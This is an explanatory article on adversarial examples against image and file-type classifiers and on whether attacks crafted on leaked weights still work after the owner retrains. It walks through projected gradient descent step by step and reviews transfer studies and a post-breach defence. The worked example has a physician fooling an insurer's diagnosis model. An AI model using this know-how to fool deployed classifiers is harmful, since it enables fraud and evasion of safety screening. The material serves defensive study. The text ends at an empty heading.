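# Why adversarial examples made on a leaked model work less well on its successor

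## Leaked models, adversarial examples and loss surfaces

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where the attacker takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and slightly raises some pixel values and lowers others. The change is called the *perturbation*, and its maximum allowed size is the *budget*. An attacker with the model's weights (the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes) has what security researchers call white-box access, and can calculate which perturbation works best against that model.

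An attack made on one model often fools another model that does the same task. Such an attack *transfers*, and the share of attacks that do so is the *transfer rate*. An owner who learns that a model's weights have leaked can train a new version, the *successor*, on the same or similar data. The attacker then has the old model's weights but not the successor's. The old attacks often still work on the successor, but attacks made with the successor's own weights would work better. How much effectiveness the old attacks lose depends on how differently the two models respond to inputs near the attacked one.

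### How a leak and a replacement unfold

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who breaks into a server and copies the weights of the classifier running on it. The owner detects the breach, retires the leaked model, moves the training data to an offline machine and deploys a successor. The attacker knows everything about the old model and can send the new one a limited number of queries, but never sees the new model's weights. The attacker also has a small dataset resembling the owner's, equal in their experiments to 10% of the original training data.

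All this assumes that the owner notices the leak. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) defend this assumption by pointing to intrusion-detection systems, access logs, and downstream errors that investigators can trace to a compromised model. If the owner misses the leak, there is no successor, and the attacker has white-box access to the model in service.

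A successor trained on entirely new data would probably share fewer weaknesses with its predecessor, but such data may be unavailable. Shan and colleagues give the example of HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions that took 20 years to assemble at two medical sites. There is also a motive to attack medical image classifiers. Ding and colleagues note that insurers use them to verify diagnoses because some physicians misdiagnose and overprescribe. An attacker may also steal several versions of a model in repeated breaches and optimise one perturbation against all of them (an *ensemble attack*). Shan and colleagues therefore score a replacement scheme by its number of breaches recoverable (NBR), the number of leaks it survives.

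Model weights do sometimes leak. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies, suffered two breaches in October 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said the earlier breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews, specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights. The accounts disagree about which breach exposed what. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, places the theft of datasets and "other AI-related data" in the second breach, which came through an outside cloud provider. The thieves were apparently after access tokens they could resell, so the weights may have been incidental.

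VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* describes an earlier leak. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that its weights were stored at lower precision, so an attacker who has it has only a close approximation of the original model.

Openly published weights put an attacker in the same position without any theft. For example, Greig reports that the software company Notion was serving open-weight models in its product through Fireworks. Google has also published the file-type classifier that Gmail's malware screening relies on. Anyone can download such a model, craft attacks on it and try them on whatever version a company runs. Shan and colleagues exclude this case because they assume a proprietary service with no very similar model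 available elsewhere.

### From probabilities to a loss

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each of its labels. The probabilities sum to 1, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. Suppose an insurer's classifier takes a photograph of a harmless mole and returns 0.90 for "mole", 0.08 for "melanoma" and 0.02 for "wart". It correctly predicts "mole".

The *negative log-likelihood* loss turns the probability of one chosen label into a penalty:

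$$\ell(F(x), y) = -\ln p_y(x)$$

Here $F$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ the chosen label and $p_y(x)$ the probability the model gives that label. For the mole photograph, the loss for "mole" is $-\ln 0.90$, or about 0.11. The loss for "melanoma" is $-\ln 0.08$, or about 2.53. The loss is near 0 when the probability is near 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

Training lowers the loss for the correct label. A *targeted attack* lowers the loss for one wrong label that the attacker has picked. A physician billing for a cancer that the patient does not have would pick "melanoma" and look for a small change to the photograph that lowers the loss for that label from 2.53. If the altered photograph gets 0.95 for "melanoma", the loss has fallen to about 0.05 and the attack has succeeded. It would also have succeeded at 0.60, with a loss of 0.51, because the model predicts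 whichever label has the highest probability. The loss therefore distinguishes between attacks that produce the same label.

### Two surfaces that share a vocabulary

When a model's weights and the label are held fixed, the loss depends only on the input image. The *loss surface* is a landscape in which each location is an image and the height is that image's loss. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so the landscape has that many horizontal directions, though drawings of it show only one or two. Each label has its own surface, so an image of a mole that lies in a valley of the "mole" surface lies on high ground in the "melanoma" surface.

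Machine-learning texts often use "loss surface" to mean the loss as a function of a model's weights, which training adjusts to reduce the loss while the data stay fixed. From here on, the term always means the loss as a function of the input. Both surfaces have gradients and minima, and a minimum in either can be sharp (the loss rises quickly around it) or flat (it rises slowly). But a flat minimum over weights is a property of a trained model, while a flat minimum over inputs is a property of one attacked image on that model.

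When the owner trains a successor, training ends at different weights, which produce a different loss surface over inputs. Training on the same task pushes both versions towards low loss on ordinary images with their correct labels, so the two surfaces should agree fairly well there. But ordinary training doesn't force them to agree on the slightly altered images that attacks produce. The difference in shape or position between the two surfaces near the attacked input is called the *loss-surface misalignment*.

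### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The attacker wants to go downhill on the leaked model's "melanoma" loss surface while staying close to the original photograph. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) does this with a short loop. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget $\epsilon$ limits each value's change to 8, and the step size $\eta$ is 2.

1. Start with a perturbation $\delta_0$ of zero, or with a small random one inside the budget.
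2. Run the altered image through the model and compute the gradient of the target label's loss with respect to the input. The gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry gives the slope: how fast the loss would rise if that value went up.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry. Where the slope is positive, lower the pixel value by 2; where it is negative, raise it by 2.
4. Add this step to the perturbation so far. If any pixel value has now moved more than 8 from where it began, set it back to exactly 8 away. This clipping is the "projection".
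5. Repeat from step 2, for a fixed number of rounds or until the loss stops falling.

In symbols, with $y_t$ for the target label:

$$\delta_n = \text{clip}_{\epsilon}\big(\delta_{n-1} - \eta \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(F(x+\delta_{n-1}), y_t))\big)$$

The minus sign makes the search go downhill, and $\delta_{n-1}$ keeps the running total. The formula in Shan and colleagues lacks both.

Such small changes have an effect because they add up. For a small step, the loss falls by roughly $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute slopes over all pixel values. If the average slope is only 0.000005 per unit, a single step of 2 across 150,528 values lowers the loss by about 1.5. In the mole example, that raises the probability of "melanoma" from 0.08 to about 0.36 in one round. This calculation depends on the right slopes, which the attacker has only for the leaked model.

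The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) and the elastic-net attack (EAD) are also common in this literature. CW minimises the size of the perturbation plus $c$ times the loss, rather than fixing a budget, and finds a good value of $c$ by binary search. EAD is a version of CW that measures size by $\beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2$, where the $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ term favours changes concentrated in few pixels.

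An *untargeted attack* aims for any wrong label. It does this by raising the loss of the true label, so every "minimum" in the account above becomes a "maximum". Ding and colleagues analyze targeted attacks and state that all their results also hold for untargeted ones.

### Where the search comes to rest

PGD can end at a true minimum inside the budget or at the budget's edge. In the first case, darkening a patch of skin, for example, makes "melanoma" more probable up to a point and less probable beyond it. The search settles near that point, hopping back and forth across it if the step size is fixed. In the second case, a larger change would lower the loss further, but the clipping step prevents it. When each pixel value has its own limit, a single perturbation can combine both cases, with some values changed by the full 8 and others by less. CW has no such edge, and it stops where any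 further drop in the loss would be outweighed by the increase in the perturbation's size.

When a minimum lies inside the perturbation budget, a small shift in the loss surface from the leaked model to its successor also shifts the best perturbation. A value at the edge of the budget stays best as long as the loss keeps falling towards that edge, as it may well do on a similar successor. Shan and colleagues illustrate their hypothesis with the common picture of an attack at the bottom of a valley, drawn in one dimension, which shows only the inside case. PGD also isn't guaranteed to find the lowest point within the budget, since it can settle in one valley while a deeper one lies elsewhere.

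### The optimality gap and the loss difference

Let $\delta_1$ be the perturbation the attacker found on the leaked model. Let $\ell_1(\delta)$ and $\ell_2(\delta)$ be the leaked model's and the successor's losses for the target label on the image with perturbation $\delta$. Let $m_1$ and $m_2$ be the lowest values of $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ over all perturbations within the budget.

The *optimality gap* compares the transferred attack with the best attack on the same model, the successor:

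$$G = \ell_2(\delta_1) - m_2$$

The *loss difference* compares two models on the same attack:

$$D = \ell_2(\delta_1) - \ell_1(\delta_1)$$

$G$ answers how far the old attack falls short of what an attacker with the successor's weights could do. It can never be negative. $D$ can be. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$D - G = m_2 - \ell_1(\delta_1)$$

If the attacker's search succeeded, $\ell_1(\delta_1)$ is close to $m_1$, and the right-hand side is close to $m_2 - m_1$. The two quantities are therefore nearly equal when the best attack on each model reaches about the same loss. This is likely when the budget is large, because the loss cannot go below zero, and both minima are close to zero if an attacker can make each model assign the wrong label a probability near 1.

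A few invented numbers illustrate the agreement and how it can fail. The probabilities are for "melanoma", and in each row the successor assigns 0.70 to the transferred attack.

| Situation | Leaked model, best attack | Successor, best attack | Loss difference | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally easy to fool | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Successor harder to fool | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
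| Successor easier to fool | 0.60 | 0.99 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

In the second row the loss difference is as large as in the first, but the old attack is almost the best possible. An owner who had made the successor more robust in general could easily misread this difference as a sign that the attack had overfitted the leaked model. In the third row the attack is far from the best possible, and the loss difference has the wrong sign.

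Shan and colleagues reason about the optimality gap but measure the loss difference, using a model's loss on an attack to approximate how close the attack is to optimal on that model. They train every version with the same architecture, which makes it plausible that the versions have roughly equal minimum losses. The loss difference is also more practical to measure, because an owner who keeps the leaked model can compute it by running a suspicious input through both versions, using whatever label the successor outputs. Computing the optimality gap would require a new attack search on the successor, starting from the original photograph, but the owner receives only the altered copy.

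## The case that an attack overfits the leaked model

Overfitting usually describes a model. For example, a skin-cancer classifier might learn that a ruler appears in most of its training photographs of melanoma, and then do worse on new photographs without rulers. Shan and colleagues apply the term to attacks. The attacker adjusts a perturbation to suit one set of weights, and part of its effectiveness is specific to those weights. The successor has different weights, so the same perturbation should work less well on it, even if it still produces the wrong label.

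### Two valleys out of line

Shan and colleagues illustrate the idea with two one-dimensional loss curves, one for each model. On the leaked model's curve, the attack is at the bottom of a valley. The successor's curve has much the same shape, but its valley is slightly to one side, so the same attack is partway up the slope. The loss there is still low enough for the successor to output the target label, but higher than at the bottom of the valley. The attacker can't correct for the shift without the successor's weights.

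The curves illustrate a hypothesis and don't plot any real model. Demontis, Melis and colleagues drew a similar picture four years earlier in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). Their attacks are untargeted, so the attacker climbs the loss curve instead of descending it. On a complex model with an irregular loss curve, the attack ends up on a local peak. When the same kind of model learns from a different dataset, the curve changes and the attack no longer works. A second attack, made on a simpler model with a smooth curve, fools both a simple and a complex target.

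This older drawing makes overfitting depend on how irregular the leaked model's loss surface is. It also shows an attack that fails outright, whereas Shan and colleagues are mainly interested in attacks that still succeed. They propose two conditions on the loss difference $D$:

- For an attack that the attacker optimised on the leaked model and that also fools the successor, $D \geq T$, where $T$ is some positive number.
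- For an ordinary input, $D \approx 0$, provided that the two versions share an architecture and both do well on ordinary data.

In the mole example, an attack that worked on both models had a $D$ of 0.31. If the two models agree closely on unaltered photographs, a difference that large is a sign of tampering. Shan and colleagues build a filter on this principle.

The picture alone doesn't guarantee the first condition, since $D$ could still be negative if the successor's valley were deeper as well as shifted.

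### Why attacks should lose something on average

A simple argument shows that $D$ can't be negative on average. Let $\delta_1$ be the best attack on the leaked model and $\delta_2$ the best attack on the successor. By definition, no attack within the budget does better on the leaked model than $\delta_1$, so

$$\ell_1(\delta_1) \leq \ell_1(\delta_2)$$

If the owner trained both versions by the same procedure, either one could equally well have been the version that leaked. Attacks then transfer equally well in both directions on average, so the average of $\ell_1(\delta_2)$ over many such pairs equals the average of $\ell_2(\delta_1)$. Together, the two facts imply that the average of $\ell_1(\delta_1)$ is at most the average of $\ell_2(\delta_1)$, so the average loss difference is zero or more.

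This holds for any architecture and any loss function. The average is exactly zero only if the best attack on one version always works as well on the other as the other's own best attack. The symmetry also makes the two versions' lowest reachable losses equal on average, so the average loss difference equals the average optimality gap. The argument assumes the attacker finds the best attack, which PGD only approximates. It also fails if the owner changes the training procedure, for instance to make the successor more robust.

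Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) develop the comparison with ordinary overfitting into a theory in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. They treat a trained model's weights as a random draw from all the sets of weights that training could have produced. A transfer attack then fits an input to a sample of models, much as ordinary training fits a model to a sample of data points, and the sample contains only one model if the attacker has just the leaked one.

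The theory compares two averages for an attacked input $z$. The empirical risk $L_E(z)$ is its average loss on the models that the attacker holds, and the population risk $L_P(z)$ is its average loss over all the models that training could have produced. For an untargeted attack, which raises the loss, Yao and colleagues define the *transferability error* as

$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

where $z^*$ is the input within the budget that has the highest population risk. This is close to the optimality gap, except that it averages over every possible successor instead of using a particular one. Yao and colleagues prove that the error is at most twice the largest difference between the empirical and population risks.

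They also derive an upper limit on the error that shrinks as the attacker gains models, with its second term falling as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ models. With a single leaked model, however, this limit is more than six times the largest possible loss, so the theory allows severe overfitting but doesn't determine how much occurs.

### Theorem 6.1 in its simplest form

Shan and colleagues want a minimum loss difference that holds for nearly every transferred attack, since an average would leave many exceptions. They prove one in Theorem 6.1 by drastically simplifying the models. Near the attacked input, they treat each model as a straight line that maps the input to a single number. The target label is also a number, $y_t$, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and $y_t$. The two lines have the same slope but different intercepts, so the successor's output is higher than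 the leaked model's by a fixed offset, $k$.

Let $r$ be the amount by which the leaked model's output falls short of $y_t$ on the attacked input. The leaked model's loss is then $r^2$. The successor's output is higher by $k$, so it falls short by $r - k$, and its loss is $(r-k)^2$. Subtracting gives the loss difference:

$$D = (r-k)^2 - r^2 = k^2 - 2kr$$

The attacker has optimised the attack until the leaked model's loss is at most some small number $\gamma$, so $r$ lies between $-\sqrt{\gamma}$ and $\sqrt{\gamma}$. The loss difference is smallest when $r = \sqrt{\gamma}$, which means that for every attack

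$$D \geq k(k - 2\sqrt{\gamma})$$

This minimum is positive whenever the offset is more than $2\sqrt{\gamma}$, which means the misalignment between the models has to be large compared with the error the attacker left on the leaked model.

Shan and colleagues also give a slightly higher threshold that most attacks exceed. They assume that $r$ is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. A fraction $p$ of attacks then have $r$ below $(2p-1)\sqrt{\gamma}$, and putting this value into the formula for $D$ gives their threshold:

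$$T = k(k + 2\sqrt{\gamma} - 4p\sqrt{\gamma})$$

For their worked example, they need a rule for when an attack transfers. They suppose that the successor outputs the target label if its loss is at most $\gamma'$. This number is larger than $\gamma$ because the attacker couldn't optimise on the successor, and in the example it is 25 times as large, so $\sqrt{\gamma'} = 5\sqrt{\gamma}$. They set the offset at $\sqrt{\gamma'} - \sqrt{\gamma} = 4\sqrt{\gamma}$, the largest value at which every attack still transfers. With $p = 0.95$,

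$$T = 4\sqrt{\gamma} \times (4 + 2 - 3.8)\sqrt{\gamma} = 8.8\gamma$$

So for 95% of the attacks, the loss on the successor exceeds the loss on the leaked model by more than $8.8\gamma$, although the loss on the leaked model was at most $\gamma$. The difference is at least $8\gamma$ for every attack, so the assumption that $r$ is spread evenly has little effect on the result.

The same formulas give the results for other offsets, keeping $\gamma' = 25\gamma$:

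| Offset $k$ | Share of attacks that transfer | Loss difference among those that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\gamma}$ | All | $-\gamma$ to $3\gamma$ |
| $2\sqrt{\gamma}$ | All | $0$ to $8\gamma$ |
| $4\sqrt{\gamma}$ | All | $8\gamma$ to $24\gamma$ |
| $5\sqrt{\gamma}$ | Half | $15\gamma$ to $25\gamma$ |
| More than $6\sqrt{\gamma}$ | None | n/a |

### How far the theorem reaches

The row for $5\sqrt{\gamma}$ contradicts part of the theorem as Shan and colleagues state it. In Case 1, they claim that no attack transfers once the offset exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma'} - \sqrt{\gamma}$, which is $4\sqrt{\gamma}$ here. Their proof compares the range of inputs where the optimised attack might lie with the range that fools the successor. Above $4\sqrt{\gamma}$, the second range no longer contains all of the first, and they conclude that the attack fails. But the ranges still overlap at $5\sqrt{\gamma}$,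 and an attack in the overlap transfers. All attacks fail only when the offset exceeds $\sqrt{\gamma'} + \sqrt{\gamma}$, or $6\sqrt{\gamma}$.

The mistake only slightly weakens the overfitting argument. The minimum of $k(k - 2\sqrt{\gamma})$ holds at any offset, so the attacks that survive between $4\sqrt{\gamma}$ and $6\sqrt{\gamma}$ still have a large loss difference. The percentages change somewhat, however. At $5\sqrt{\gamma}$, only 90% of the surviving attacks exceed the threshold calculated for 95%, because the attacks that failed were among those with the largest loss differences.

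If two models' outputs differ by $k$ at the attacked input, their squared losses differ by $k^2 - 2kr$, whatever the shape of the models elsewhere. Assuming straight lines with equal slopes only keeps $k$ the same from one attack to the next. Two years later, Ding and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, analysed versions whose straight decision boundaries have different slopes. They proved that no attacks transfer if the slopes have opposite signs and the boundaries cross in a suitable place.

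A more serious limitation is that the theorem doesn't explain the offset. Shan and colleagues assume that the two models agree on ordinary inputs and differ near attacked ones. Two lines with equal slopes would be as far apart at the original photograph as at the altered one, so the lines can describe only a small region around the attack. The theorem converts a difference in outputs into a difference in losses, but experiments must show whether the outputs of real models differ near attacked inputs and nowhere else.

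The experiments also use negative log-likelihood, while the proof uses squared loss. Squared loss is the same for an output that is too high and one that is equally far too low, so an offset in either direction can hurt the attack. The proof relies on this symmetry when it treats the two directions as equivalent, but negative log-likelihood isn't symmetric. If the successor's score for "melanoma" is higher than the leaked model's and the other scores are unchanged, the probability of "melanoma" rises and the loss falls. An offset in that direction helps the attacker and makes $D$ negative.

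In practice, $D$ can't fall far below zero, because attackers usually leave almost no loss on the leaked model. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, over 97% of PGD attacks reached a probability of 100% on the leaked version. The averaging argument applies to any loss, including log loss. But neither point shows that the difference is large, and the theorem's threshold doesn't carry over to log loss.

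### The difference measured on image classifiers

Shan and colleagues measured the loss difference on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images of ten kinds of object. They trained 100 versions of a classifier and picked versions at random to serve as the leaked model and the successor. They then attacked each of 500 test images on the leaked version with PGD, CW and EAD. They calculated the loss difference for every original and altered image, using the label the successor output.

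For the unaltered images, the loss differences were centred on 0 and bounded by 0.5. The loss differences for attacks were consistently higher. PGD attacks made from one leaked version had a difference of about 1.62, and Shan and colleagues found still higher values for CW and EAD, which they regard as stronger attacks.

These figures are easier to interpret as probabilities. With negative log-likelihood, the loss difference is the logarithm of a ratio:

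$$D = \ln \frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

$p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the leaked model and the successor assign to the target label. A difference of 0.5 means that the leaked model's probability is about 1.6 times the successor's. At a difference of 1.62 it is about five times the successor's, so if the leaked model assigns the target label a probability of 1, the successor assigns it about 0.20.

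With ten labels, the top one can have a probability as low as 0.20, but only if the remaining 0.80 is spread over at least five others. The successor's top label can never have a probability below 0.10, which caps the loss difference on this task at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. PGD's figure of 1.62 is about 70% of that maximum. Attacks that failed to transfer can't have produced such values, because in those cases the successor outputs a label to which the leaked model assigned a very low probability, and the difference is negative.

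Success rates make retraining look much less effective than the loss differences do. Averaged over the three attacks and four image-classification tasks, 97.2% of attacks succeeded on the leaked versions and 86.6% on the next version when no filter was in place. On CIFAR10, the loss differences show that many of the attacks that still worked had gone from succeeding with near-certainty to succeeding narrowly, as the picture of the two valleys predicts.

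Both versions came from the same procedure, and the successor was chosen at random, so there is no reason to expect it to be more robust than the leaked model. This matters because a successor that was harder to fool in general would also produce a positive loss difference, as the previous section's table showed.

It is less clear how much of the difference ordinary retraining would produce on its own. Shan and colleagues trained each version with its own hidden distribution, meaning secret extra images unrelated to the task, to make the loss surfaces differ. The figure of 1.62 combines this deliberate misalignment with any caused by ordinary retraining, and the CIFAR10 comparison doesn't separate them.

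### Evidence from ordinary retraining

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) provides a test without hidden distributions. It studies Magika, the Google classifier that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from each file, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end. The attacker uses the model's gradients to find the bytes that most affect the classification and replaces a few of them, and the budget is the number of bytes changed.

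The test set contained 1,130 files, ten from each of 113 file types. An attacker with direct access to the target model succeeded 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also trained models on similar data with different random seeds, which changed the models' starting weights and the order of the training data. Attacks that altered ten bytes to fool one of these models succeeded on another only 35% of the time. The true drop may be larger, since the direct attack needed only five bytes to reach 90% in an earlier test.

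Nasr and colleagues also fitted each attack to several retrained models at once. As they added models, the success rate on the unseen target approached that of a direct attack. We would expect this if the attacks had been overfitting, because an attack fitted to more models depends less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

The drop to 35% is surprising because Ding and colleagues argue that versions of a model share most of their weaknesses if they differ only in their starting weights or the order of their training data. They say their experiments on image classifiers confirm this. Part of their argument comes from linear support vector machines, simple classifiers that training brings to the same boundary from any starting point. Neural networks such as Magika can end up with different weights each time, so that part of the argument doesn't directly apply to them.

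The attacks' different budgets may explain the rest of the disagreement. An attack on an image can adjust every pixel value slightly and often makes the leaked model nearly certain of the wrong label. An attack that can change only ten bytes of a file may barely push it across the boundary between two file types, and a small difference between the two models' boundaries could then undo it. In that case, the Magika result is good evidence that retraining alone shifts the loss surface, but weaker evidence that the attacks had found deep minima specific to the leaked model. Nasr and colleagues report success rates rather than losses, so their experiment doesn't show whether the 35% of attacks that still worked on the new model had a higher loss there.

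## The case that a retrained model inherits the weakness

The opposing case is that the two versions do the same task and learn from the same or similar data, so they probably rely on many of the same patterns. Suppose an attack on a skin-lesion classifier exploits a faint texture that is common in photographs of melanoma. A successor trained on those photographs has probably learned the texture too, and new weights won't remove the weakness. On this view, retraining alone gives an owner very little protection. The old perturbation may no longer be the best one, but the attacker only needs the insurer's new classifier to output "melanoma". Shan and colleagues' experiments give this view some support, since 86.6% of their attacks still worked on the next version without a filter.

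### Early experiments on handwritten digits

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined the term "adversarial example" and found that such examples transfer. Most of its transfer experiments used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Each attack looked for the smallest perturbation that made a given model output a wrong digit, so the altered image ended up only just inside that digit's region. PGD, in contrast, keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed.

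"Intriguing properties of neural networks" first tested six models of different designs, all trained on the same images, by trying the attacks made on each model against the other five. Success rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%. Every rate above 40% came from attacks made on two linear classifiers that took unusually large perturbations to fool, averaging 0.10 and 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The two ordinary neural networks took only about 0.06. Attacks made on the larger of these two networks fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and attacks made on the smaller one fooled the larger 6.6% of the time.

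A second experiment separated the effect of the training data from that of the design. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on one half and network C, which had A's design, on the other. They then enlarged each perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.10 per pixel and repeated the test.

| Attack made on | Tried on | What differs | Smallest perturbation | Enlarged perturbation |
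|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Layer sizes | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | Layer sizes | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | Training images | 5.9% | 43% |
| C | A | Training images | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | C | Both | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | B | Both | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | All three | n/a | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The smallest perturbations barely transferred between A and C. These networks already misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images, so the attacks added only a few percentage points to the error rate. The enlarged perturbations caused far more errors than noise of the same size, even in a network trained on none of the leaked network's training images.

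Networks A and B are the closest match to a leaked model and its successor because they were trained on the same images, and an owner who retrains usually reuses the data. Nearly every enlarged attack made on one also succeeded on the other, even though their layer sizes differed, and an owner who retrains might not change them. Shared training images evidently mattered more than a shared design.

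Szegedy and colleagues concluded that their attacks were "somewhat universal" and not just a result of overfitting to one network or training set. They also wrote that the attacks' effectiveness "decreases considerably" on networks trained on different images, so both sides of the later argument can cite this experiment.

### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed that adversarial examples fill broad regions. They argued that neural networks, despite their complexity, respond almost linearly to changes of the size that attacks make, so the direction of a perturbation matters much more than the exact point it reaches. On this account, any direction that partly follows the loss gradient will work if the attacker can go far enough along it. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples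 might occupy tiny pockets, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. That would make transfer puzzling, because two complicated models would need pockets in the same places.

A simplified version of the mole example illustrates how much slack this gives the attacker. Suppose both versions are linear and start with probabilities of 0.90 for "mole" and 0.08 for "melanoma". To change the label, the attacker has to overcome a lead of $\ln(0.90/0.08)$, or about 2.4. Suppose also that changing any pixel value by one unit shifts the lead by 0.00001, in a direction that depends on the sign of that value's weight. On the leaked model, the attacker moves all 150,528 values by the full budget of 8, each in the helpful direction:

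$$8 \times 0.00001 \times 150{,}528 \approx 12.0$$

On the successor, let 30% of the weights have the opposite sign. Those changes now work against the attacker, and the total shift is

$$(0.7 - 0.3) \times 12.0 \approx 4.8$$

The attack loses 60% of its force on the successor but is still twice as strong as necessary. The successor gives "melanoma" a probability of about 0.92, compared with 0.9999 on the leaked model. The optimality gap is only about 0.09 because both probabilities are close to 1. The attack would fail only if at least 40% of the signs differed between the two models, and 50% would differ by chance alone.

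Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesise that different networks learn similar weights because networks trained on the same data all resemble a linear classifier trained on that data. This linear classifier comes out much the same from different samples of the data because learning algorithms generalise.

Researchers tested the idea by attacking a deep network on MNIST and giving the altered images to two other models: a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near particular points and is therefore far from linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce a match about 11% of the time.

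The linear classifier's closer agreement fits the hypothesis, but the RBF network's result fits less well, because that network isn't linear and still agreed far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network behaves linearly to some extent, and they acknowledge that their hypothesis doesn't explain every transferred mistake. Another possible explanation is that some digits look alike, so any competent model might tend to classify an altered 4 as a 9.

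The same work includes an early measurement of the effect of changing the random seed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST with different seeds and combined their predictions. Attacks designed against all twelve gave the combined predictions an error rate of 91.1%. Attacks designed against only one still gave 87.9%, so knowing one network's weights was almost as useful as knowing all twelve. This somewhat overstates the attacker's success against a new network, because the attacked network was itself one of the twelve. The attacks could also change each pixel by a quarter of its full range, which is a large amount.

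### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The linear explanation implies that two models should share many directions of attack. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, set out to count them. The gradient gives the single most effective direction, but an attacker may not need all of its effect. Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for a set of directions, all at right angles to one another, that each retained enough of it. If $k$ such directions each retain a fraction $\alpha$ of the gradient's effect, geometry requires that

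$$k\alpha^2 \leq 1$$

so there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. If a fifth of the effect is enough to change the label, for example, there can be 25.

For a pair of fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of about 44 directions per image that fooled the attacked network, and about 25 of these also fooled the other network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the other network 89% of the time. The overlap was much smaller for convolutional networks, which dominated image classification at the time. Only about two of roughly 15 directions transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

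They also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries, where the predicted label changes. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached an ordinary network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The second network's boundary was typically only 0.32 away from the first one's, so an attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will usually cross both. The attacks in this experiment had a size of 5, far more than necessary. Even when the second network had trained on adversarial examples as a defence, its boundary was only 0.63 away from the first one's.

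These distances help explain the earlier digit results. Converted to the same scale, Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations had a size of about 1.7 and their enlarged ones about 2.8. The smallest went just past the leaked network's boundary, so a small shift in the successor's boundary would undo them. The enlarged ones went far enough past it to survive such a shift.

However, close boundaries can't be the whole explanation. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) objects that similarity is symmetrical, while transfer can work better in one direction than the other. In the table above, for example, the smallest attacks on A fooled B four times as often as the smallest attacks on B fooled A. According to the paper, whether an attack transfers depends only on whether one of the target's boundaries separates the original input from the altered one. Similar boundaries make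 this more likely but don't guarantee it.

An attack that uses no model provides the most direct evidence that some weaknesses come from the data. Tramèr and colleagues calculated the average images of a 3 and a 7, then shifted each digit along the difference between them. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%. A convolutional network lost less accuracy, falling from 99.9% to 76%.

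This attack doesn't use a leaked model, so it can't overfit one. A successor trained on the same digits should be about as vulnerable as its predecessor. But the attack is inefficient: it used a shift of size 4, more than twice the distance at which an attack tailored to one network typically crossed the boundary in the ten-digit experiments. Leaked weights let the attacker do more with a shift of the same size, and retraining could reduce that advantage.

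Tramèr and colleagues then tested whether accurate but fragile models must share weaknesses, and found a counterexample. They took images of 3s and 7s and altered two central pixels so that their values had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model can't use this signal, because neither pixel is informative without the other. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two models. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but attacks made on one didn't work on the other.

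Two models that do the same task may not share weaknesses if they learn different features of the data. But an owner who retrains the same architecture on the same data can't rely on this, because nothing in that procedure pushes the successor towards different features.

### Fragile features that really predict the label

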